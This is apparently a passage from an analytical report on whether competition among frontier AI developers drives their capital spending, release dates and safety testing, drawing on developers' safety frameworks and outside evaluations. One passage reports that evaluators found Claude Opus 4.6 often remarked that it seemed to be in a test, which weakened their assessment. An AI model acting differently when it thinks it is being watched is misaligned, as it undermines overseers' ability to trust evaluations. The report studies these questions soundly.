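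Unmet demand from cloud customers cannot explain Meta's spending, which grew faster than that of the other three even though Meta had no cloud business in 2025. In July 2026, news reports said that Meta was planning to sell spare computing power to outsiders. FactSet infers from this that Meta's own needs were not absorbing everything it was building. Other motives, such as improving its advertising or betting on future products, could still explain that growth.

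### Cheap capital

If easy money was the main cause of the boom, the boom should have slowed as money became harder to find. Companies did start with plenty of cash. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital investment, and that they have been drawing down this reserve since.

But spending kept accelerating as cash ran short. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown 23% a year. According to FactSet, new borrowing rose from 9% of the five companies' capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. In June 2026 Alphabet arranged to sell almost $85 billion of shares. Investors have also become less patient. InternetUA reports that Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion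 after its October results, though slowing advertising growth was part of the reason. Alphabet kept its 2026 guidance and said it would spend significantly more in 2027.

Capital is still available. A recent $25 billion bond from Amazon drew orders for two and a half times that amount. Access to capital helps explain how the companies can spend this much, but it doesn't explain well why they want to. Apple could also have raised the money, but *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds no comparable jump in Apple's spending.

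### Reaction to rivals

Apple's restraint is also some evidence against the racing explanation, since a rich technology company could watch the others build and choose not to follow. It fits the demand explanation better, because Apple does not rent out computing power on their scale. Analysts who look only at the four biggest spenders will miss cases like Apple, because they have selected companies for their heavy spending.

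Executives usually justify the spending by its expected returns. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of under-investing was far greater than the risk of over-investing, partly because Alphabet could put spare capacity to other uses. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that a significantly larger investment was "very likely to be profitable", according to Invezz. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in October 2026 that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on the Amazon and Alphabet calls that month.

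These remarks fit parallel growth at least as well as a race. A company that under-invests might lose customers to a rival or simply miss sales. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that cloud companies' spending is partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Such spending is a reaction to rivals, but companies in most industries react to rivals in this way.

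Two other statements sound more like those of companies in a race. Zuckerberg has said that Meta will have "industry-leading levels of compute". A company with that goal needs more computing power whenever its rivals buy more, and less if they stop. In July 2026 Pichai said that Alphabet was putting a lot of computing power into its Gemini 4 model so that it could compete with the leading models at the time of its release. This is almost exactly what a company in a real race would do. But Pichai was talking about one model, and Alphabet's data centres also run Google Search, YouTube and other companies' software.

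Some of the companies' dealings with each other are hard to reconcile with a winner-takes-all race. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, yet it rents chips to Google. Google supplies its own AI chips to Anthropic and Meta. If a company expected whoever reached AGI first to dominate everyone else, it would have good reason to keep its chips for itself.

### Bidding for researchers

Companies respond to rivals faster with pay than with construction. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Later that month Wired reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff in a message that the company was revising its pay. Meta has since told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of its cost growth in 2026, largely because of technical hires, particularly in AI.

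This is better evidence of a reaction than anything in the construction figures, because OpenAI responded to a named rival within weeks. However, it was reacting to the loss of its staff. Employers in any tight labour market raise pay when a competitor starts poaching, and OpenAI could have raised pay without changing the speed of its research.

### Missing estimates

There seems to be no published estimate of the reaction effect in spending by the large AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from a study of AI adoption by companies in 12 European Union countries (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). According to the UCLA Anderson Review's summary, companies are more inclined to adopt AI when they learn that domestic competitors are doing so, but learning about foreign competitors does not sway those lagging behind. This finding may not apply to the large AI companies, because buying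 an AI service is a far smaller decision than building a data centre.

Theoretical work is easier to find. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market, and shows how this leads firms to invest too much. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) also argues that firms have an incentive to over-invest in their AI models to stay ahead. Theory had predicted a race among drug companies too. These economic models explain how a race would affect spending, but they can't be evidence that one exists because they assume the rivalry.

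### How the totals mislead

Published totals differ even for past years. For the same four companies in 2025, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion, using Bloomberg's calculations, while Platformonomics gives $416 billion. Such gaps arise partly because companies define capital spending differently. Epoch AI explains that Microsoft's figure includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Meta counts only the repayments on such leases, and Alphabet counts only cash purchases. Amazon's total also includes warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. Of the roughly $135 billion that Platformonomics attributes to Amazon in 2025, almost $40 billion was unrelated to AWS.

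Comparing long-term commitments with annual budgets causes bigger errors. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's October filing lists $1.08 trillion in long-term commitments, stretching past 2031. Someone who compared that total with a rival's annual budget would wrongly infer a fivefold escalation. Oracle's commitments include some leases that run for 15 to 19 years. Leasing can also hide spending. Meta owns only 20% of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana and will pay to use it, so most of the construction cost stays out of its capital spending.

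Because construction takes so long, spending figures can give the wrong order in which companies decided to invest. A company that decides first but waits two years for a power connection will appear to follow one that decided later and found a site with power. Spending can also change without any change in plans. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

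The financial ties between cloud companies and AI developers undermine the evidence on demand. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money renting that company's chips. The cloud company records $10 billion of sales, and its growth looks like a reason to build more. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this loop between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Anthropic and its two backers, Amazon and Google. The backers also profit when the developer's value rises. Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake in a single quarter of 2025. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, so it loses less from Anthropic's success than a rival without a stake would.

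OpenAI and Anthropic are also such large customers that FactSet lists dependence on them as a risk for the cloud companies. If the two developers are racing each other, each will rent more computing power because of the other, and Amazon and Microsoft will report those rentals as strong customer demand. A race between developers could therefore be driving the construction even if no cloud company is reacting to another.

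### What spending can settle

Spending figures are most useful for ruling out simple explanations. The American companies are not matching Chinese budgets, or each other's dollar for dollar, and cheap money alone can't explain why spending sped up as cash ran short. The figures can't show whether a cloud company is spending because it fears its rivals or because it has a long queue of customers, and they don't measure the risks a developer takes with its models.

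Of the four companies, Amazon seems the most driven by opportunity and Meta the most by its rivals. Alphabet probably responds to both. The evidence that Meta and Alphabet are reacting to rivals comes more from their chief executives' statements than from the amounts they have spent. It would be much stronger if either company cut its investment plans after a rival ran into trouble specific to that rival. There have been few chances to observe this, and there may be few in 2027, when Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars.

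## Whether release dates respond to rivals

A company needs a year or more to build a data centre, but it can move a product launch in an afternoon. If developers react to each other, outsiders should be able to see it first in their launch dates. But because a date is so easy to move, even a clear reaction may involve very little extra speed or risk.

### What to count

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, 2026) counts 44 by five developers over almost the same period. Part of the difference comes from the two extra developers, but SwiftAlerts also left out minor updates, and it warns that reasonable people would draw the line elsewhere. Researchers should define a flagship release before they look at the dates, since a loose definition will make almost any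 developer seem to be speeding up.

Several sizes of a model launched on the same day should count as one release. GPT-5.6 therefore counts once, although OpenAI released it in three versions in July 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Specialised products such as Google's voice model Gemini 3.8 Live are best left out of the count.

Preview versions make it harder to decide which release dates to count. In 2025 Google released previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, 6 May and 5 June, and the finished version on 17 June. Counting all four dates gives about one release a month, while counting only the first gives a gap of eight months before Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro.

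An announcement can also come long before a release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. It makes sense to record both dates, because a lab can easily respond to a rival by announcing early. Even good datasets disagree about dates. For the first Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, Epoch AI gives 25 March as the publication date and 9 April as the version release date, while another of its lists gives 31 March. These differences hardly affect a yearly average, but they would invalidate a test of whether two launches fell on the same day.

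The time between a developer's own releases roughly measures its pace, while the time between its release and a rival's measures timing. The gap between rivals' releases shrinks when more developers start releasing models, even if none of them speeds up. For example, if five developers each release a model every 50 days, a new model comes out every 10 days on average. Segreto finds that the average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026, and attributes much of the fall to the growing number of developers.

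### How long developers wait

The table's first two columns of figures are SwiftAlerts' counts. The last two are calculated from Epoch AI's dates and its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In these two columns, a model counts only if it scored higher than all of its developer's earlier models. "Pro" versions, which are more expensive settings of an existing model, don't count.

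| | Major releases, 2023 to June 2026 | Of these, in the last 12 months | New best models used, 2025 | Median gap between them, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 5 | 66 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 4 | 98 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 3 | 119 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 3 | 158 |
| xAI | not counted | not counted | 2 | 142 |

A median from three launches is unreliable because it rests on only two gaps, and the xAI figure is just the time from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Medians for 2023 would be even less reliable, because Segreto counts only eight releases that year across all seven developers.

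Segreto's yearly averages, which include smaller models, show a clear speedup at two companies. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. SwiftAlerts also finds that these two sped up. It finds that Google's pace was flat until a burst of releases in the spring of 2026, and that DeepSeek's was steady.

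### A test for clustering

If developers time their launches against each other, the launches should fall close together more often than they would by chance. Suppose A and B each release 12 models a year on random days. B's launch days, together with the day before and the day after each, cover at most 36 of the year's 365 days. Allowing for overlaps, each of A's launches has a 9.4% chance of falling within a day of one of B's, so A should have about 1.1 matches a year. Three or more matches would happen in about 10% of years, and five or more in about 0.3%.

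But companies don't choose launch days at random. All 18 of Anthropic's model launches between January 2025 and 9 November 2026 fell on weekdays. If both A and B launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, chance alone would produce two matches a year, and the probability of five or more would be about 3.5%, ten times as high as if they chose days at random.

Conferences can also cause release dates to cluster. Google holds its developer conference every May, and it released new versions of its Flash model on 20 May 2025 and 19 May 2026. Companies can also time announcements around a rival's conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference opened. Shared hardware cycles align dates more slowly. Companies that receive the same new generation of chips in the same quarter may finish training within weeks of each other without paying attention to their rivals.

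The 2025 dates allow a small test. The table lists 15 new best models from that year, all launched by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. No two models from different companies launched within a day of each other, while chance would produce 0.7 such pairs on average. Five pairs launched within a week of each other, compared with 3.4 expected by chance. If launch dates were random, a count that high would occur in roughly one year in four. Three of the five pairs come from a single run between 13 November and 1 December, when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek launched in turn.

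A looser rule adds one same-day match. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. But with six Anthropic launches that year and about eight from OpenAI, there was about a one in three chance that at least one pair would fall within a day of each other by chance alone. So the 2025 dates show no more clustering than chance could explain, although a test this small would detect only the most obvious imitation.

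### Launches moved because of a rival

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The news site ForkLog reports that the companies had planned to launch at the same time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. According to OODA Loop, executives of the two companies were trading barbs that week, and both companies had Super Bowl advertisements coming up. Anthropic's motive is inferred from the timing, but it is hard to think of a reason for a 15-minute change other than to release before OpenAI. The change did not make either company's model ready any sooner.

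A week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but that launch seems to have kept to its schedule, since Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in a couple of weeks. It is unclear whether OpenAI brought forward any other releases.

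GPT-5.2 is the strongest case of a release date responding to a rival. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days later. That was 28 days after GPT-5.1, whereas OpenAI's two previous gaps that year were 113 and 98 days. Fortune (2025) presented the launch as an attempt to silence concerns that OpenAI was falling behind Google and Anthropic, after an internal "code red". According to The Verge, OpenAI had first planned the launch for later in December. If so, Google's success brought it forward by three weeks at most.

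A company can move the launch of a nearly finished model within a few weeks, but it can't train and test a new one that quickly, so nearly all the work on GPT-5.2 must have come before Gemini 3 Pro appeared. Cutting months from development would be a much larger reaction, and it could reduce the time for safety tests. To show that a company did this, a researcher would need a dated internal plan from before the rival's launch, or testimony from staff about work the company dropped.

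The knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data mostly ends, is a weaker clue. TechInformed (2026) gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released as a preview in February 2026, so part of the work on the model was probably more than a year old at launch. If the gap between cutoff and release shrank steadily from model to model, that would suggest Google was taking less time to get each one out, but it wouldn't explain why.

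### Faster research

The main alternative explanation for shorter gaps between releases is that research has become faster. A developer that needs half as long to make the same improvement can release models twice as often, whatever its competitors do.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.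 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

The published figure behind this comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%.

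OpenAI likewise says its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Altman said using the model had let the company ship it much faster. If rivalry alone set the pace of releases, Google and DeepSeek should have sped up as steadily as OpenAI and Anthropic, since they face the same competitors. SwiftAlerts' counts fit faster research better than rivalry alone, but they would also fit more money or a decision to release more often.

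The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance caused the faster improvement. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's jump might be the same advance in training, a year later. Epoch AI's figures support the first half of this account. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

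METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree mostly about what sustains the pace now, and METR has seen evidence on that question that nostalgebraist has not. Anthropic could have sped up without reacting to a rival on either account, though on nostalgebraist's it may have learned from one.

Faster research explains how a company can release models sooner, but not why it wants to. Anthropic may be automating its research partly because it expects OpenAI to do the same. Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate other developers, so it was clearly thinking about their progress. But it could want rivals to go slower without speeding up its own work because of them.

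Release dates also miss models a company has built but not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clearer once its internal models are included. A developer with a stronger model in reserve can choose when to launch it, so a short gap between releases may reflect that choice more than the speed of the research.

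### Smaller and more frequent updates

Companies can also shorten the gaps between releases by shipping improvements in smaller pieces. Segreto thinks the gaps have shrunk recently in part because developers stopped saving their improvements for one big annual model, and points out that they can make that switch only once.

Anthropic's launch dates can show how much this matters. The 2025 dates come from Epoch AI. The 2026 dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, except the latest model's, which comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. For 2026, whether a model was Anthropic's new best is judged from the company's own descriptions, counting only models on general release.

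| | 2025 | 2026, to 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model | 6 launches, median gap 55 days | 12 launches, median gap 21 days |
| New best models only | 5 launches, median gap 66 days | 6 launches, median gap 69 days |

Anthropic now launches models more than twice as often, but it has not been replacing its best model any sooner. The other six launches of 2026 were mostly cheaper or faster alternatives. For example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as close to Claude Fable 5 at half the price. If METR is right about the pace of improvement, faster research has produced larger improvements from one best model to the next and a wider range of products, rather than earlier releases of the best models.

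The investor Tunguz finds something similar across the major developers. Their combined release rate was flat from November 2025. The best score on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, jumped by at least three points about every three and a half months.

The extra launches could still be a reaction to rivals. Segreto argues that a developer that slows down loses customers within a quarter, but gives no figures. Price cuts are consistent with competitive pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost 20% less per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, than the models they replaced. Cheaper computing could also explain these cuts, and even if competition forced them, price cuts are normal in commercial rivalry. They don't show that Anthropic took more risk or released its most capable models sooner.

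## Whether competition shortens safety testing

Launching three weeks early to beat a rival does little harm if the safety tests are already complete, but a developer that cuts three weeks of testing to do so is accepting more risk. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much competition shortens safety testing at AI developers. The best study of this kind of pressure is about scientists who determine the structures of proteins and rush to publish before their rivals.

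### A test among protein scientists

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the protein structures they solve. Journals require the deposit before they publish a paper, so the archive shows roughly when each team finished. It also includes a quality score for every structure. The main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first on record for its protein.

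Hill and Stein count a project as a race if a second team had already deposited its own structure of the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public. This identifies the teams that turned out to have a rival, but scientists act on the rivals they expect. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's "potential", meaning how heavily other papers were likely to cite its structure, given what scientists knew beforehand. Proteins with high potential attract more teams. About 10% of projects on proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were races, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile.

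The researchers measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the months a team may spend growing crystals. Their quality index combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the structure and data held back for checking, and the share of implausible bond angles. Teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones (11% faster), and the high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

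Quality might fall as potential rises because important proteins are harder to solve well. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to deposit a wide variety of structures for others to use. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they lose little if another team finishes first. As potential rose, the quality of their work fell less steeply than at other laboratories, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The difference between the two kinds of laboratory implies that competition made teams finish high-potential structures over four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

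The structural genomics groups were also much faster overall, even though they had the least reason to race. They took an average of 0.6 years to go from data to deposit, compared with 1.7 years for the other laboratories, largely because they seldom stop to write a paper. Their structures scored slightly better too, though they were somewhat simpler. A team's speed is therefore not a reliable sign that it is racing.

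For the same reason, safety testing at an AI developer is a sign of racing if it gets shorter when rivals get closer, and shrinks by more than it does where being first matters less. A short safety test is not a sign of racing by itself.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that almost certainly had a rival, and others to imagine one that almost certainly did not. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months and those without in 17, but the first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the quality checks they planned. People may be able to work much faster without dropping many checks, or they may not like to admit that they would skip some.

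The study's direct comparison is less clear-cut. Teams that turned out to have a rival finished about five months sooner than the rest, with no measurable loss of quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to their imprecise record of who had a rival. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the finding on quality depends on the measure of potential and on the comparison group.

The penalty for losing these races is modest. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the second team's paper is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and gets 21% fewer citations. So people may hurry even when finishing second brings most of the benefit of finishing first. An AI developer could likewise shorten its safety tests even if it doesn't believe the winner takes everything.

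### What to record for each model

The most useful figure for an AI model is its safety testing window, which is how long testers have the model, or a near-final version of it, before release. Staff and outside testers should have their windows recorded separately, because outsiders often get access later. The version tested also matters, because developers may keep training a model after giving testers an early version, and the results may not hold for the version customers get.

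The delay between a model's release and its system card is easy to measure, but it shows when the developer published its results, not how long it tested the model. Even a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing, since forty testers may do as much in a week as ten do in a month. To tell, we would also need to know the number of testers and the computing power they used, which are much harder to find out.

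A researcher would also need to choose a measure of rivalry in advance, such as whether a competitor had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index in the month before the launch. Suppose a developer normally tests its flagship models for 30 days, but only for 18 when a rival has just taken the lead. Its small, cheap models, which don't compete for the lead, normally get 12 days of testing, and 10 when a rival has just taken the lead. Better testing software might have saved two days on every model, which leaves ten days to attribute to competition. This estimate holds only if nothing else affected the flagship models differently, which is also the main assumption behind Hill and Stein's comparison.

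There is too little public information for this calculation. The table covers seven models and draws on the developers' system cards and METR's reports. Apollo Research, also listed in the table, tests models for deceptive behaviour. A dash means no length of access is given.

| Model | Release | Outside testers' access before release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 25 March 2025 | – | about 3 weeks later |
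| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR, about 3 weeks | same day |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Apollo Research, early version | same day |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | – | 42 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR, about 4 weeks | same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | – | same day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research, 12 days, early versions | same day |

METR had slightly longer to test GPT-5 than o3, the only like-for-like comparison in the table. Apollo Research had 12 days with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic launched the model within minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but outsiders don't know whether Apollo would have had longer if OpenAI had launched nothing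 that week.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. The company said this was because the release was experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documents when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, before releasing the finished version in June.

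xAI published nothing comparable when it launched Grok 4 that July. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The card is dated 20 August.

Neither case shows that a developer skipped tests. The cases also can't be explained simply by competition delaying the cards. OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up their releases more than anyone else, yet they published a card on launch day for each of their models in the table. xAI may have hurried because it was a young company trying to catch up, or it may have had too few people to write the card.

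OpenAI has also published system cards late or not at all. GPT-4o's card came out 87 days after the model's launch in May 2024. GPT-4.1 launched without one in April 2025 because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model. In its *Preparedness Framework*, a safety framework from the same month, OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", which leaves it to decide what counts as major. A researcher who counts missing cards has to account for such publication rules.

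This measure has also become less useful since January 2026, when California began requiring developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. A card published on launch day may now show only that the developer is obeying the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is partly a response to that law and to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

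### Reports of rushed tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. According to the newspaper's sources, the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The report supports the claim that a fixed date compressed the safety tests, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. If they chose it to get ahead of Google's developer conference the next day, this would be a case of competition shortening a safety test.

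In April 2025, the Financial Times made the broader claim that OpenAI had cut back on safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the story, in which eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their tests, and that the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months testers had for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) retells it too. These articles all rest on the same reporting, so they count as one piece of evidence.

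OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly. o3 came out five days after the story, and METR's access to it suggests that at least one outside group had weeks rather than days to test it. This is compatible with the story, since different testers can get access at different times.

Accounts from eight people with inside knowledge are good evidence that testing had become shorter, but weaker evidence about the cause. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had fewer close competitors, but it also had less experience of testing such models and released them less often. Comparing GPT-4 with the models of 2025 therefore mixes the effect of competition with two years of other changes and, in Hill and Stein's terms, lacks a comparison group.

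### Other reasons for a short window

OpenAI attributed its shorter testing to automation, and its framework shows how that could work. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to misuse the model, follows only if an internal safety group thinks it necessary. If the automated results are clear enough, OpenAI can skip this slower work and cut most of the testing time.

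Automated tests may also be replacing some human testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted it to find at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for rewards for finding such weaknesses. The company compared the two using reward programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and in October it declared the goal met, nearly three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the result covers only one kind of safeguard. But if software can match hundreds of people at this task, a week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a week did in 2023.

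Developers can also reuse earlier work. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already tested. Under its framework, a smaller model derived from one that fell below the danger thresholds ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. Developers now release more small updates, so the average testing window would fall even if they did as much testing in total. A company that used to test one large release for 60 days might now test six updates for 10 days each.

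Some testing now happens earlier in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of training runs in which models use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI therefore learned much of what it knew about Astra's risks before any testing period that an outsider would have measured.

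A company can have a good reason to test less often. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter schedule had led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

If these explanations fully accounted for shorter testing windows, the windows should shrink by about as much when no rival is close, and total effort on testing should hold steady or grow. The Financial Times's sources described fewer resources as well as less time, which fits cost-cutting or haste better than efficiency. Competition can also lead to automation, since a developer might automate its tests to launch before a rival, and the new tests could still be as good as the old ones.

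### Clauses about rivals

Safety frameworks offer more direct evidence, because some developers use them to state how their precautions depend on their competitors. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

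A safety test can be short for many reasons, and outsiders have to guess which one applied. In this clause, OpenAI itself gives the reason. A company that ignored its rivals would have little cause to write such a clause, so under parallel growth it is much less likely to appear than a short test. But the clause only permits a change, and companies write escape clauses for situations they never expect. This one would also be triggered by a rival's carelessness, not its progress.

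Under OpenAI's framework, when the internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similar models that other companies have already released. This is part of the ordinary procedure, and the promise of a public announcement does not cover it, so outsiders could miss competitors' influence here.

If every developer adopted the clause, they could not easily push each other into weakening their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and a second company both have safeguards worth 10 points on some scale. Neither can relax them first, because each may do so only after someone else has released a system with weaker safeguards. But the least careful developer determines how far the others can drop. If a third developer without such a clause releases a system with safeguards worth 3, the other two could both drop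 to 4, provided they judged that overall risk would not rise much.

The same revision also loosened the framework in a way that had no stated connection to rivals. Goldman and Kahn's (2025) *OpenAI updated its safety framework* reports that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, because it says these harms don't meet its definition of severe harm. Dropping a category means fewer required tests, but not every such change is a sign of racing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after the reports of shorter testing, though that timing can't show that one led to the other.

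Anthropic's policy has changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund call this its most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

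Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The company has loosened a commitment because of what it expects its rivals to do, which is close to the definition of racing.

An appendix comes even closer to answering the counterfactual question. It covers models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". So Anthropic is committed to more caution if its rivals fall behind than if they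 are close. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is not a firm commitment.

Competition could also lengthen Anthropic's testing if its rivals are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does.

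Anthropic has also publicly cited competition. It told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more personal account from inside Anthropic, says that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If so, the rewrite was less of a sudden reaction to the competition of 2026 than it looked, but Anthropic's caution has also depended on its rivals for longer than it seemed.

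A company that wants to grow faster has a motive to blame its competitors, and may also sincerely misjudge them. These clauses are therefore good evidence of what Anthropic and OpenAI are prepared to do in response to a rival, but weaker evidence of what they have done. Anthropic's policy provides a way to check what the company has done. If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the risks other developers already pose, its published risk report must explain how it compares with competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. Researchers can record each time Anthropic uses this argument, although the company may redact parts of the public version of a report.

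### Evaluators inside the companies

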